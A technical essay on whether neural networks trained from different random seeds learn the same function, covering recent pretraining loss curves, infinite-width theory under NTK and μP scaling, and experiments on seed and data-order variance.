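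GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Later models scored below 0.8, and OpenAI associates a model at about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The faster decline cannot continue for long, because from a loss of 0.76 nats it would reach zero in under five years, and the minimum possible loss is above zero.

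Anthropic followed on December 4, when Kaplan, its chief science officer, published a loss curve that also falls over time. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, describes a series from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model's loss was markedly lower.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says the figures behind OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. Longer tokens carry more nats each, so a missing correction would probably make the improvement look smaller than it was. The same post mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Its author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

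If the figures are comparable, each new low in loss shows that earlier models were above the floor by at least the difference between their loss and the new low. GPT-4's excess loss on this code must have been at least 0.91 − 0.76 = 0.15 nats, so the Pinsker bound for two models of its quality can be no tighter than 0.55. If a future model reaches 0.68, the model at 0.76 must have had an excess of at least 0.08 nats, and the bound for two models like it can be no tighter than 0.4.

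This is a problem for the premise that large models are already close to the optimum. On OpenAI's code, the models of 2025 clearly were not, and a loss that is still falling quickly doesn't show where it will stop. But whatever the minimum loss is, any drop in loss brings newer models closer to it by the same amount. The premise therefore seems more accurate as a description of the trend than of current models.

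The fall is also weak evidence about size in particular, because the curves plot loss against time, and better data and methods can lower loss without a larger model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the drop in 2026 came from fixing that problem, applying two years of accumulated research and then using computing power that had become available in the meantime. 机器之心 quotes Anthropic's chief architect as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and that people often overestimate the amount.

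Each kind of text has its own irreducible loss, so even a precise loss on OpenAI's code would not give the distance to the minimum for text in general. OpenAI's 0.76 nats per token is less than half the 1.69 that DeepMind estimated as the irreducible loss for its training text, which shows only that the two numbers are for different material. Irreducible loss varies even between kinds of web text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the equivalent of 0.411 nats per byte for a collection chosen for its educational quality and 0.317 for their recent web sample.

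A model that improves on one kind of text may not improve on another. *Paloma* (2023) is a benchmark that measures language models' loss on many sources of text. It includes three models trained only on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. These models had high losses on some other sources, including a collection of code in 100 programming languages. On some of these sources, their loss did not fall steadily as they trained on more text.

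## Whether infinitely wide networks learn a deterministic function

Training runs can agree without being close to the optimum, as the largest Delphi models do. Width may be one reason. A wide network adds up the contributions of many units with random starting weights, and an average of many independent random numbers hardly varies. If this averaging still held after training, two very wide networks would compute nearly the same function, whether or not that function was close to the optimum.

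The infinite-width limit is the behaviour a network approaches as its layers widen while its depth, training data and number of training steps stay the same. The trained function is deterministic in this limit if the random starting weights no longer affect it. Whether they still affect it depends on how the size of the weights and the learning rate change with width.

### The untrained network

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units,

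f(x) = (1/√n) × Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x),

where φ is the nonlinear function and the starting weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. At the start of training, the factor 1/√n has the same effect as giving the output weights a variance of 1/n, which is common practice. The terms in the sum have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum grows only as √n. Dividing by √n leaves an output whose typical size does not depend on n. With a hundred units or a million, the output at a given input varies just as much from seed to seed.

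As n grows, the outputs at any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and its covariance function describes how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, derive this covariance for several architectures. For ReLU units without biases, and two inputs of equal length at an angle θ, the correlation between the outputs is

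(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

The covariance between the network's outputs on two inputs is 1 if the inputs are identical, 0.5 if they are about 71° apart and 0.32 if they are at right angles. At infinite width, this covariance is the same for every seed, but each seed still produces a different function. The same holds for deeper networks and for networks with convolutional or attention layers.

### Training with a fixed kernel

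A training step that changes the output at one input usually changes it at others too. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures this coupling:

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights of (∂f(x)/∂weight) × (∂f(x′)/∂weight).

If K(x, x′) is large and positive, a step that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x. Under the 1/√n scaling, training changes each hidden activation by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n, but the many small changes together still move the output. In the limit, K is the same for every seed and stays constant during training. At finite width, K varies between seeds. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (Geiger, Jacot and colleagues, 2019) estimates that this variation is of order N^(−1/4).

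With squared loss and a constant kernel, the equation for training is linear and has an exact solution. Let X be the training inputs, Y their labels and f₀ the untrained function. At the end of training,

f(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ Y + f₀(x) − K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ f₀(X).

The first term is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the kernel, so it is the same for every seed. The other two terms come from the untrained function. Training corrects that function completely at the training inputs but only partly at other inputs, so some of the untrained function remains there.

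Suppose there is one training input x₁, with label 2, and K(x,x₁)/K(x₁,x₁) is 0.5 at a test input x. The trained output is then

f(x) = 1 + f₀(x) − 0.5 f₀(x₁).

A seed whose untrained outputs are 1 at both x and the training input x₁ ends at 1.5 at x. A seed that starts at −1 at x and −0.6 at x₁ ends at 0.3 at x. After training, both give exactly 2 at x₁.

If the untrained outputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the leftover at x has variance

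1 + 0.5² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

At x₁, the kernel ratio and the correlation are both 1, so the variance is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Training removes all the disagreement between runs at this training input, but only a quarter of the variance at the test input x, where two runs still have an average squared difference of 1.5. Making the network wider cannot reduce this difference. Adding a second training input, unrelated to the first but with the same ratio and correlation with x, would lower the variance at x to 0.5.

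These numbers apply when only the output weights are trained, because the kernel then equals the covariance of the untrained outputs. In that case, 0.75 is also the uncertainty at x under exact Bayesian inference with the distribution of untrained functions as the prior and a noise-free label. Training both layers gives a different kernel. For a ReLU network and inputs 71° apart, the correlation is still 0.5, but the kernel ratio is 0.35 and the leftover variance is about 0.77.

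### Starting from a zero output

Both leftover terms contain f₀, so they vanish if the network's output starts at zero everywhere. One way to do this is to subtract the untrained network's output from the current output throughout training. The subtracted output is fixed, so subtracting it doesn't change the derivatives with respect to the weights or the kernel. Another way is to build the hidden layer from pairs of identical units with opposite output weights, whose contributions cancel at the start. Every infinitely wide run then ends at the kernel prediction, which is 1 in the example.

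This prediction is also the average over infinitely many ordinary seeds, since the leftover averages to zero. A single run that starts from zero is therefore as accurate as an infinite ensemble, and lowers the expected squared error at x by 0.75. But starting from zero adds no information about x. The disagreement between ordinary seeds at least indicated that one training label provides little information about the test input, and this indication is lost when runs start from zero, because they all agree.

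### Mean-field scaling and μP

Mean-field scaling replaces the factor 1/√n with 1/n. The random terms still add up to about √n, so the untrained output has a typical size of 1/√n, which is about 0.01 with 10,000 units and zero in the limit. The smaller factor also shrinks the gradients, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to n. Each hidden unit then moves by an amount that does not shrink with width, so the network's features change even in the limit.

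Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show why the trained function is deterministic, one training step at a time. At the start, the units are independent draws from one distribution. The output is an average over them, so the law of large numbers fixes its value. Each unit's update depends only on its own weights, the current batch and the network's output on that batch. Since the output is the same for every seed, the update rule is too. After the update, the units are draws from a single new distribution, and the output, still an average over them, again has a fixed value. The same argument applies to each later step.

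Individual weights remain random throughout. Two such networks need not share any units, because only the distribution of units has to match. Earlier results for two-layer networks describe training as changes in this distribution. *Law of large numbers and central limit theorem* extends these results to training with small batches and added noise, and *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (2026) restates that the distribution follows a deterministic path as width grows.

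A wide network whose features change during training has to start with an output near zero. Suppose a network has n = 10,000 units with output weights of ±1/√n, or ±1/100. At the start, the activations are unrelated to the signs of these weights, so the units' contributions mostly cancel and leave an output of about 1. If training then moves each activation by 1 in the direction of its output weight's sign, the changes add up and the output changes by 100. This change grows as √n, so it has no finite limit. With output weights of ±1/n, or ±1/10,000, the output changes by 1, but its starting value is only about 0.01.

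Yang and Hu prove a general version of this for a broad family of scalings in which weights and learning rates vary as powers of the width n. If the outputs stay finite and the function changes during training, then either the kernel stays constant or the features change, but not both. Whenever the features change, the infinitely wide network starts as the zero function.

The maximal update parametrization (μP) extends mean-field scaling to deeper networks. It keeps the usual variance of 1/n for weights between hidden layers, shrinks the output by a further factor of √n and enlarges the updates to the first layer. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to mean-field scaling. Deeper networks are harder to analyze because the same random matrices carry activations forward and gradients backward, but Yang and Hu find that the trained function is still deterministic. Their theorems require a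 smooth activation function, so strictly they cover smoothed versions of ReLU, not ReLU itself.

| Scaling | Untrained function | Change in each hidden activation | Trained function, same batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, constant learning rate | Random | Grows with width | No finite limit |
| Standard, learning rate proportional to 1/n | Random | Shrinks as 1/√n | Random |
| NTK | Random | Shrinks as 1/√n | Random, unless the output starts at zero |
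| Mean-field and μP | Zero | Does not shrink | Deterministic |

Ordinary finite networks start from a random function and change their features during training, but none of these limits reproduces both properties with finite outputs. Golikov (2020), in *Dynamically Stable Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, proposes a corrected mean-field limit that has both, and finds that it approximates finite networks better than the other limits. In this corrected limit, networks with different seeds start from different functions even at infinite width.

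### Randomness from the order of the data

The deterministic result for μP holds for a given sequence of batches. Changing the seed also changes the order of the data, which can still affect the learned function in the infinite-width limit.

Yang and Hu's formula for a linear network with one hidden layer makes this easy to check. In the infinite-width limit, four numbers, A, B, C and D, describe the network, and its output for input x is (AC + BD)x. Training starts with A = D = 1 and B = C = 0, so the output starts at zero. Each step adds g(C, D) to (A, B) and g(A, B) to (C, D), using the values from before the step, where g = (learning rate) × x × (label − output).

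Two infinitely wide networks trained on the same examples can learn different functions if the order of the examples differs. Suppose the data contain the input 1 twice, once with label 1 and once with label 0, and the learning rate is 0.25. If label 1 comes first, the first step raises the output at that input to 0.5, and the second lowers it to 0.24. If label 0 comes first, the output is already 0, so the first step changes nothing and the second raises it to 0.5.

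Many earlier two-layer results have no randomness from data order because they use steps that shrink as the network widens. As De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks*, each step in those results moves a unit by an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the width, so a network ten times as wide takes ten times as many steps to cover the same distance. Each step uses a fresh example, so the noise from single examples averages out. If the movement per step does not shrink with width, as in μP, a noise term remains.

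De Bortoli and colleagues model this noise as independent for each unit, so it would still average out of the network's output. But in real training, all units are trained on the same batch, so their errors are correlated. In *Stochastic Modified Flows, Mean-Field Limits and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Gess, Kassing and Konarovskyi (2023) model the noise as common to all units. For small learning rates, its strength is proportional to the square root of the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a hundredth would therefore reduce these fluctuations to about a tenth over the same training time, but adding units would not remove them.

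### Different limits for different designs

Even when infinitely wide networks agree across seeds, networks of different designs can learn different functions. In the example with one training label, a ReLU network that trains only its output weights predicts 1 at an input 71° away, while one that trains both layers predicts 0.70. Both networks are infinitely wide and their predictions start at zero, but their kernels differ. Among classifiers with one hidden layer, Golikov counts 13 distinct limits, depending on how the starting weights and learning rates change with width.

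There is more than one way to widen a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Its attention layers contain several heads, each of which combines information from different tokens differently, and a designer can enlarge the heads or add more of them. According to work cited in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), enlarging the heads without limit effectively produces a transformer with a single head. Adding heads of a fixed size leads to a different limit, which is closer to how developers usually scale their models.

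A deterministic function also need not be Bayes-optimal. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time at some input, and the training set records one outcome there. A fully trained NTK network reproduces that outcome, so it predicts 1 or 0 instead of 0.7. The expected excess squared error at that input, over the two possible recorded outcomes, is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, even though all seeds trained on the same data agree there. Stopping training early can reduce the error, but infinite width does not make up for having only one observation.

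Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, training a mean-field network reaches the lowest possible loss. *Law of large numbers and central limit theorem* (2022) describes these results as partial.

### Long training and great depth

Most of these theorems fix the number of steps first and then let the width grow. The order matters if training amplifies small differences, as Kwok and colleagues observed early in real runs. Two μP networks with a million units start with outputs roughly 0.001 apart. If this gap doubled at every training step, it would reach about 1 after ten steps. Wide enough networks would keep the gap small for any fixed number of steps, but the required width would quadruple with each additional step. Real training does not double every difference at every step, but theorems of this kind do not rule out large differences after a long run.

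With a large learning rate, the infinite-width limit can fail after a few steps. Bahri and colleagues analyse a linear network with one hidden layer of n units, trained on a single example whose target is 0. When the learning rate times the kernel is 3, each step at first multiplies the output by −2. At infinite width, the output would keep doubling in size. In a finite network, the kernel begins to fall once the output reaches a size of about √n, and training can then stabilise. With a million units and a starting output of about 1, the output reaches that size in roughly ten steps.

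The evidence on longer runs is mixed. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* cites experiments in which finite μP networks and the functions they learned stayed close to the infinite-width limit over long training runs. It also cites work showing that deviations from it can build up within a few steps, especially under log loss.

Depth raises a similar problem, because a model that grows deeper as fast as it grows wider does not approach the usual infinite-width limit. In an untrained deep linear network of width n, the average fourth power of an activation is (1 + 2/n)^depth times its value for a normal distribution. At a fixed depth, this factor approaches 1 as the network widens. If the depth equals the width, it approaches about 7.4, so the activations never become normally distributed. Bahri and colleagues explain that the ratio of depth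 to width also governs how far training departs from the infinite-width solution.

### Transformers and adaptive optimisers

Two papers from May 2026 let depth and width grow together in transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the size of these additions matters much as the output factor does in a wide layer. Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* that multiplying each addition by 1/depth leads to an ordinary differential equation, which has no random term, while multiplying by 1/√depth leads to a stochastic differential equation, in which randomness can remain.

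Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, use the 1/depth scaling. They study AdamW, an optimiser common in language-model training that adapts the step for each weight and steadily shrinks the weights. They prove that the network approaches a limit as the numbers of layers and heads grow, with an error that shrinks as

1/L + 1/(L^(1/3) H^(1/2)),

where L is the number of layers and H the number of heads. In the limit, the only randomness left comes from the sampling of the training data. The guarantee covers all inputs within a bounded region, including inputs that were not in the training set.

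The proof depends on AdamW shrinking the weights, which keeps them within a bounded region throughout training. The gradients in an attention layer can grow with the cube of the weights, and directly extending earlier arguments would give error bounds that grow triply exponentially with the number of steps. The constant in Gibson and Reisinger's bound still depends on the number of steps, and they leave extending the result to unlimited training for future work.

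Their transformer also differs from current language models. It has only attention layers, without normalisation or the ordinary hidden layers that usually sit between them. Its attention is unmasked, so each token can draw on later tokens, whereas a model that predicts the next word can use only earlier ones. This makes it closer to image models and to language models that fill in missing words.

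Barboni and colleagues study a similar unmasked transformer and prove that, from a given starting distribution of weights, training in infinitely small steps on the full data follows exactly one path. Their proof that this path reaches the lowest possible training loss requires that the loss start small enough and that the attention kernel satisfy a further condition.

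## How seed variance falls as networks widen

In the infinite-width limit under μP, networks that see the same batches learn the same function whatever their starting weights. At finite width, the learned function still depends somewhat on the starting weights. The simplest theory predicts that the resulting variance in the output is proportional to 1/n, where n is the width, so doubling the width should halve the variance.

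### The 1/n law

Under μP, the output is an average over the n units in the last hidden layer, and in a very wide network these units behave like independent draws from one distribution. If one unit's contribution has variance 1 across draws, the average of n contributions has variance 1/n. The difference between two independent runs has twice that variance, so the average squared difference is 0.02 with 100 units and 0.0002 with 10,000. The typical gap between the outputs is the square root of this, so it falls only from 0.14 to 0.014. At fixed depth, this tenfold reduction takes about 10,000 times as many parameters.

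Units in a network aren't quite independent, because training adjusts all of them in response to the same output error. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) account for this dependence in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*. They describe a network by its outputs and by kernels, which are averages over units that measure, for example, how similarly a layer responds to two inputs. They start with the fluctuation each average would have if the units were independent, then add the effects of a change in one average on the others, in later layers and at later training steps. These effects can enlarge or shrink the variance, but to leading order it stays proportional to 1/n. The derivation meets the standards of physics but is not a formal proof.

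### How the variance changes during training

Take a network with fixed features and a starting output of zero, and train it on one input with label 1. The error on that input shrinks as e^(−Kt), where t is training time and K is the tangent kernel at the input. At finite width, K depends on the seed. Suppose it is 0.9 in one network and 1.1 in another. At t = 1 the remaining errors are 0.41 and 0.33, and at t = 5 they are 0.011 and 0.004. The two networks agree at the start, drift apart while they learn at different speeds, and agree again once both have fitted the label. If K has mean λ and variance κ/n, the variance of the error is roughly

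(κ/n) × t² × e^(−2λt),

which peaks at t = 1/λ.

The two networks still disagree on a test input after training. Each network's final prediction is the kernel between the test and training inputs, divided by K. If that kernel is 0.5 in both networks, their final predictions are 0.56 and 0.45.

Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same pattern when features change. They trained 1,000 networks, each with 256 hidden units, on a single example. The variance on the training input rose and then fell to zero, while the variance on a test input rose and levelled off. Networks whose features changed more ended with less variance on the test input.

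Larger training sets increase seed variance. For a two-layer linear network of width n trained on P unrelated inputs, Bordelon and Pehlevan find that seed variance adds an amount of order P/n to the training loss, and that the leading-order theory breaks down once P is comparable to n. Real datasets usually contain far more examples than a layer has units. Their inputs overlap, so the P/n figure doesn't carry over directly, but the 1/n law isn't guaranteed to hold for datasets that large.

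Bordelon and Pehlevan trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, from eight starting points at each width. Wider networks varied less from seed to seed when compared at equal training accuracy, but they varied more after the same amount of training because they had learned faster.

### Depth works against width

Each layer passes its fluctuations on to the next and adds its own. Bahri and colleagues' factor for an untrained linear network of L layers, (1 + 2/n)^L, also gives the variance of the squared length of the activation vector. Relative to the squared mean, that variance is

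(1 + 2/n)^L − 1,

or about 2L/n when that is small. Ten layers of 100 units and 100 layers of 1,000 units both give 0.22.

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, find that finite-width effects are proportional to the ratio of depth to width, and that fluctuations can begin to dominate as depth approaches width. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the variance of the kernels accumulated from layer to layer in trained linear networks of depth four. Stronger feature learning made this accumulation steeper, although the kernels' average size grew faster than their fluctuations. Doubling depth along with width would therefore not be expected to reduce this source of variance, unless the design also shrinks what each layer adds, as in the transformers that Gibson and Reisinger analysed.

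### Predictions at realistic widths

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested how wide a network must be before it behaves like an infinitely wide one. They trained networks of many widths under μP, mostly on data the networks saw only once, and gave every width the same data in the same order. Width here means the number of channels in an image network, or the length of the vector that represents each token in a transformer.

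| Data | Network | Training | Width close to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million generated images | ResNet-18 | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet, about 1 million photographs | ResNet-18 | Four passes, with heavy random alterations | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, encyclopedia text | Four-layer transformer that fills in hidden tokens | One pass | About 4,000 |

All these widths are within the range that practitioners use. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288.

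The agreement covers individual predictions as well as average loss. For each test input, Vyas and colleagues compared each network's logit for the correct answer with the widest network's. The root-mean-square difference over the test inputs shrank steadily with width. Wider networks could match the widest one better partly because they are closer to it in width, so they also compared networks of neighbouring widths, and those differences shrank too.

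These comparisons are between networks of different widths, so they do not directly measure disagreement between seeds. A narrow network could differ from a wide one in the same way on every seed.

Agreement lasted throughout training only on CIFAR-5m. On the harder tasks, all the wide networks began with the same loss curve, and then the narrower ones fell behind, the narrowest first. Small differences in learning speed can explain this, because they compound. If one network learns some part of the task 2% more slowly than another, its remaining error on that part is 2% larger at t = 1 and 22% larger at t = 10. A wider network therefore follows the infinite-width limit for longer, but not indefinitely.

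Late in training, the losses also stopped following the 1/n law. Vyas and colleagues fitted the ImageNet and Wikitext-103 losses with a constant plus a power of n. The fits were excellent, which suggests that the losses approach a limit, but the exponents differed between the tasks and were far from the value of 1 that the leading-order theory gives.

The networks' internals also became more alike with width. After training on CIFAR-5m, the values entering the last block's units were no longer normally distributed, but their distribution was nearly the same at every width. In each layer, the pattern of similarities between images matched across widths, even in fine detail. In the transformers, the attention matrices, which record how much each token draws on every other token, became almost identical.

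This consistency depends on μP. Under NTK scaling, wider networks changed their features less and learned CIFAR-10 more slowly, so networks of different practical widths behaved differently. Under standard scaling with one learning rate for all widths, the widest transformers failed to learn properly.

### Variance and the bias of narrow networks

Vyas and colleagues split the gap between a narrow network and an infinitely wide one into two parts. Averaging over many seeds removes the first part, the variance, and leaves the bias of narrow width, which is the difference between that average and the infinite-width network. Suppose the infinite-width output is 1.0, and two narrow networks give 0.79 and 0.81. They differ by only 0.02, but their average is 0.2 too low.

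In the single-pass experiments, bias and variance were both small at large widths. At narrow widths, averaging helped, but the bias was much larger than the variance, especially on the harder tasks. One wide network outperformed an ensemble of narrower ones. On ImageNet, averaging three networks removed most of the variance, so larger ensembles would not have matched the wide network.

The bias arises because finite width shifts the average kernel as well as making it fluctuate. In small networks that learned a polynomial, Vyas and colleagues found that narrowness barely changed the speeds at which the kernel could learn different patterns, but more of the target fell into the patterns it learned slowly. Every seed has this bias, so comparing two seeds of the same width cannot reveal it. Narrow networks can agree well with one another while all being far from the function a wider network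 would learn.

Repeated passes over a smaller dataset weakened the agreement. On a 200,000-image subset of CIFAR-5m, neither the variance nor the bias in the training loss went to zero at the largest widths tested, though both approached zero on test images. The training losses were nearly zero, so the absolute differences were tiny, and Vyas and colleagues used a logarithmic scale to show them. When half the labels in a 50,000-image set were corrupted, the variance was much larger, and some ensembles of narrow networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones.

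Vyas and colleagues held training time fixed as width grew, whereas developers usually train larger models for longer. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, increased model size and training time together. They trained transformers of about 10 million to 80 million parameters, each for the length of time that made the best use of its computation. They then subtracted the estimated irreducible loss from each loss curve and divided the remaining loss and the training time by their final values. The resulting curves for different sizes fell on top of one another. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the differences between sizes late in training were smaller than the variation between seeds of one size.

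A sum of two power laws, one in training time and one in model size, explains why the rescaled loss curves match. If the excess loss follows this formula, the best use of computation keeps the two terms in a fixed ratio, so the rescaled curve is the same at every size. The match extends the consistency of wide networks to longer training, but only for their loss curves, not their individual predictions.

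### Starting weights and data order

The 1/n law describes only the variance caused by different starting weights. Vyas and colleagues trained every member of an ensemble on the same batches in the same order, so the variance they measured excludes the effect of data order, which can persist even at infinite width.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports a test of whether sources of randomness contribute separately to variance, using 4,000 runs on CIFAR-10 for each setting. With 64 passes over the data, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points when the starting weights, data order and image alterations all varied, and 0.158 when only the starting weights varied. If the sources contributed separately, their variances would add, and three equal contributions would each give a standard deviation of 0.092. A single source gave clearly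 less variation than all three together only in short runs.

Predictions on individual images follow the same pattern. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, pairs of small image networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only the starting weights differed, 10.6% when only the data order differed, and 10.7% when everything did. A single source of randomness can therefore produce nearly the full amount of disagreement. This may explain why, in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), fixing the data order alone did not reduce disagreement but fixing it together with the starting weights did.

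Newer experiments extend this to language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens, five for each setting. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights differed, 0.0072 when only the data order differed and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs are too few to rank the two sources, but either one alone produces well over half of the combined figure. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that benchmark scores of larger, 1.3-billion-parameter models also varied substantially when only the starting weights changed.

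Starting weights and data order also interact. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten seeds, pretrained a model on each of the 90 new pairings, and measured how well the models generalised after fine-tuning. A seed's original score correlated at −0.12 with the average score of its starting weights under other data orders, and at 0.02 with the average score of its data order under other starting weights. With only one run per pairing, chance may have hidden weak effects, but the results don't support the idea that some starting weights are good regardless of data order.

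Training can remove the effect of the starting weights' scale even when the seed still affects the predictions. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied this scale in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%, although every network fitted the training images. A well-tuned recipe with a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights removed the difference. The CIFAR-10 runs with 64 passes used a similar recipe, but their predictions still depended on the seed.

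### Tiny perturbations

If almost any source of randomness produces the full disagreement, the size of the initial disturbance may hardly matter. In CIFAR-10 runs with 128 passes, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports 5.19% disagreement between runs with entirely different seeds, and 5.14% between runs that differed only in having one starting weight multiplied by 1.001. In the 2021 experiments, the smallest change that a computer could store in one weight led to 10.6% disagreement, compared with 10.7% for all sources of randomness together. Linear models given the same change made exactly the same predictions as before, but networks with just one hidden layer were unstable.

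This seems hard to reconcile with a smooth 1/n law, under which one weight among millions should have almost no effect. Kwok and colleagues (ICML 2025) measured the divergence by the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between two sets of weights. For a 20-layer image network, perturbing the starting weights by 0.01% produced a large barrier by the end of training. The same perturbation after just 0.5% of training produced a much smaller one.

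Reordering a network's hidden units can create a barrier without changing the function it computes, so a barrier alone does not prove that two networks compute different functions. Kwok and colleagues therefore searched for the reordering that best aligned the two networks, and the barrier did not shrink. The search might have missed a better alignment, but the same method does lower barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights. Its failure on two copies of one network therefore suggests that the copies compute different functions.

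Comparing outputs provides more direct evidence. Two networks that compute the same function with different weights give the same output for every test image, so averaging their outputs cannot improve accuracy. In the 2021 experiments, averaging two networks whose initial weights differed by one bit raised accuracy by 1.82 percentage points, the same gain as for two networks with different seeds. Kwok and colleagues also found that pairs of networks with less similar representations generally made better ensembles, though not when they fine-tuned vision transformers on CIFAR-100.

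The functions differ mainly in which images they get wrong, and their overall quality is nearly the same. The 2023 analysis estimates that, after 64 passes through the training data, the variance in accuracy between runs is a twentieth as large on the whole distribution of CIFAR-10 images as on the test set. A run that scores unusually well on one half of the test images does almost no better than average on the other half.

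The 1/n law and the perturbation experiments also answer different questions. The law describes how much disagreement remains at a given width, and the experiments show how small a disturbance can produce it. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* has figures for both:

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Disagreement, all sources | Disagreement, one bit changed | Correlation of outputs, all sources |
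|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 20.1% | 19.8% | 0.924 |
| ResNet-14 | 10.7% | 10.6% | 0.871 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 4.7% | 0.808 |

The larger networks disagreed on fewer labels, but a one-bit change still produced nearly all of the disagreement. The correlation between their full outputs fell, so the drop in label disagreement is weak evidence that their functions were converging. These networks also differed in depth and trained for hundreds of passes under ordinary scaling, so they do not test the 1/n law.

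The wide networks that Kwok and colleagues found more stable were also shallower, with about the same number of parameters as the standard ones. Increasing the learning rate more slowly at the start of training improved stability further in these networks, but perturbing their starting weights still produced barriers. These results are consistent with the infinite-width theorems, which hold for a fixed length of training.

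Tiny disturbances do not always have such large effects. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained image generators and scored them with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. When they repeated a run with every seed fixed, small hardware differences moved the final weights apart by 5–6% of their size. Yet the standard deviation of the score was only 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the seeds varied. FID describes a whole set of images, so the generators may have differed more on individual images than their scores indicate.

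Dufour and colleagues also compared four model sizes, using μP to set the learning rate. Larger models had better FID scores that varied less across seeds in absolute terms, but the standard deviation barely shrank relative to the average, staying at roughly 1–2% of it at every size. The runs also differed in data order and in the random noise added at each training step, which the 1/n law doesn't cover.

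## Disagreement that remains when training data are fixed

In Vyas and colleagues' experiments, agreement weakened when the networks made repeated passes over a smaller dataset. A larger network can fit a small dataset in more ways, so extra capacity could make runs disagree more, depending on which fits training tends to produce.

### Many fits to the same examples

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* plots 100 random-feature models trained on the same six points. The data do not determine the weights, and the models' predictions differ from one another at inputs between the training points. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights converges to the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

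This preference can make larger models agree more, even though more weight settings fit their training data. Suppose there is one training input, with label 2, and its random features have a correlation of 0.5 with those of a test input. If the features are normally distributed, a model with D of them predicts 1 at the test input on average, with a variance across seeds of 3/(D − 2). The variance is 3 with three features, 0.3 with 12 and 0.03 with 102. Each added feature gives the weights another direction in which they could change without changing the fit to the training input, but training from zero never moves them in that direction.

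With one training example and only one or two features, the variance is infinite because the training input's features are sometimes all close to zero. The model then needs very large weights to fit the label, and these distort its predictions on other inputs. With P training examples and D features, the variance is proportional to 1/(D − P − 1), so it is largest when the model has barely enough features to fit the data.

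### The peak near exact fitting

Geiger and colleagues found a similar peak in ordinary networks. They trained five-layer networks of many sizes on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, to tell odd digits from even ones. The test error peaked sharply near N*, the smallest parameter count at which the networks reached the lowest possible training loss, and then fell slowly towards about 5.4% as the networks grew.

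Averaging 20 networks of the same size made the test error nearly flat beyond N*, so most of the improvement from extra size in that range came from lower seed variance. Geiger and colleagues estimate that the typical deviation of one network from the average falls as N^(−1/4), which matches the 1/n law for the variance. They also argue heuristically that the magnitude of the learned function diverges near N*, roughly as 1/(N − N*).

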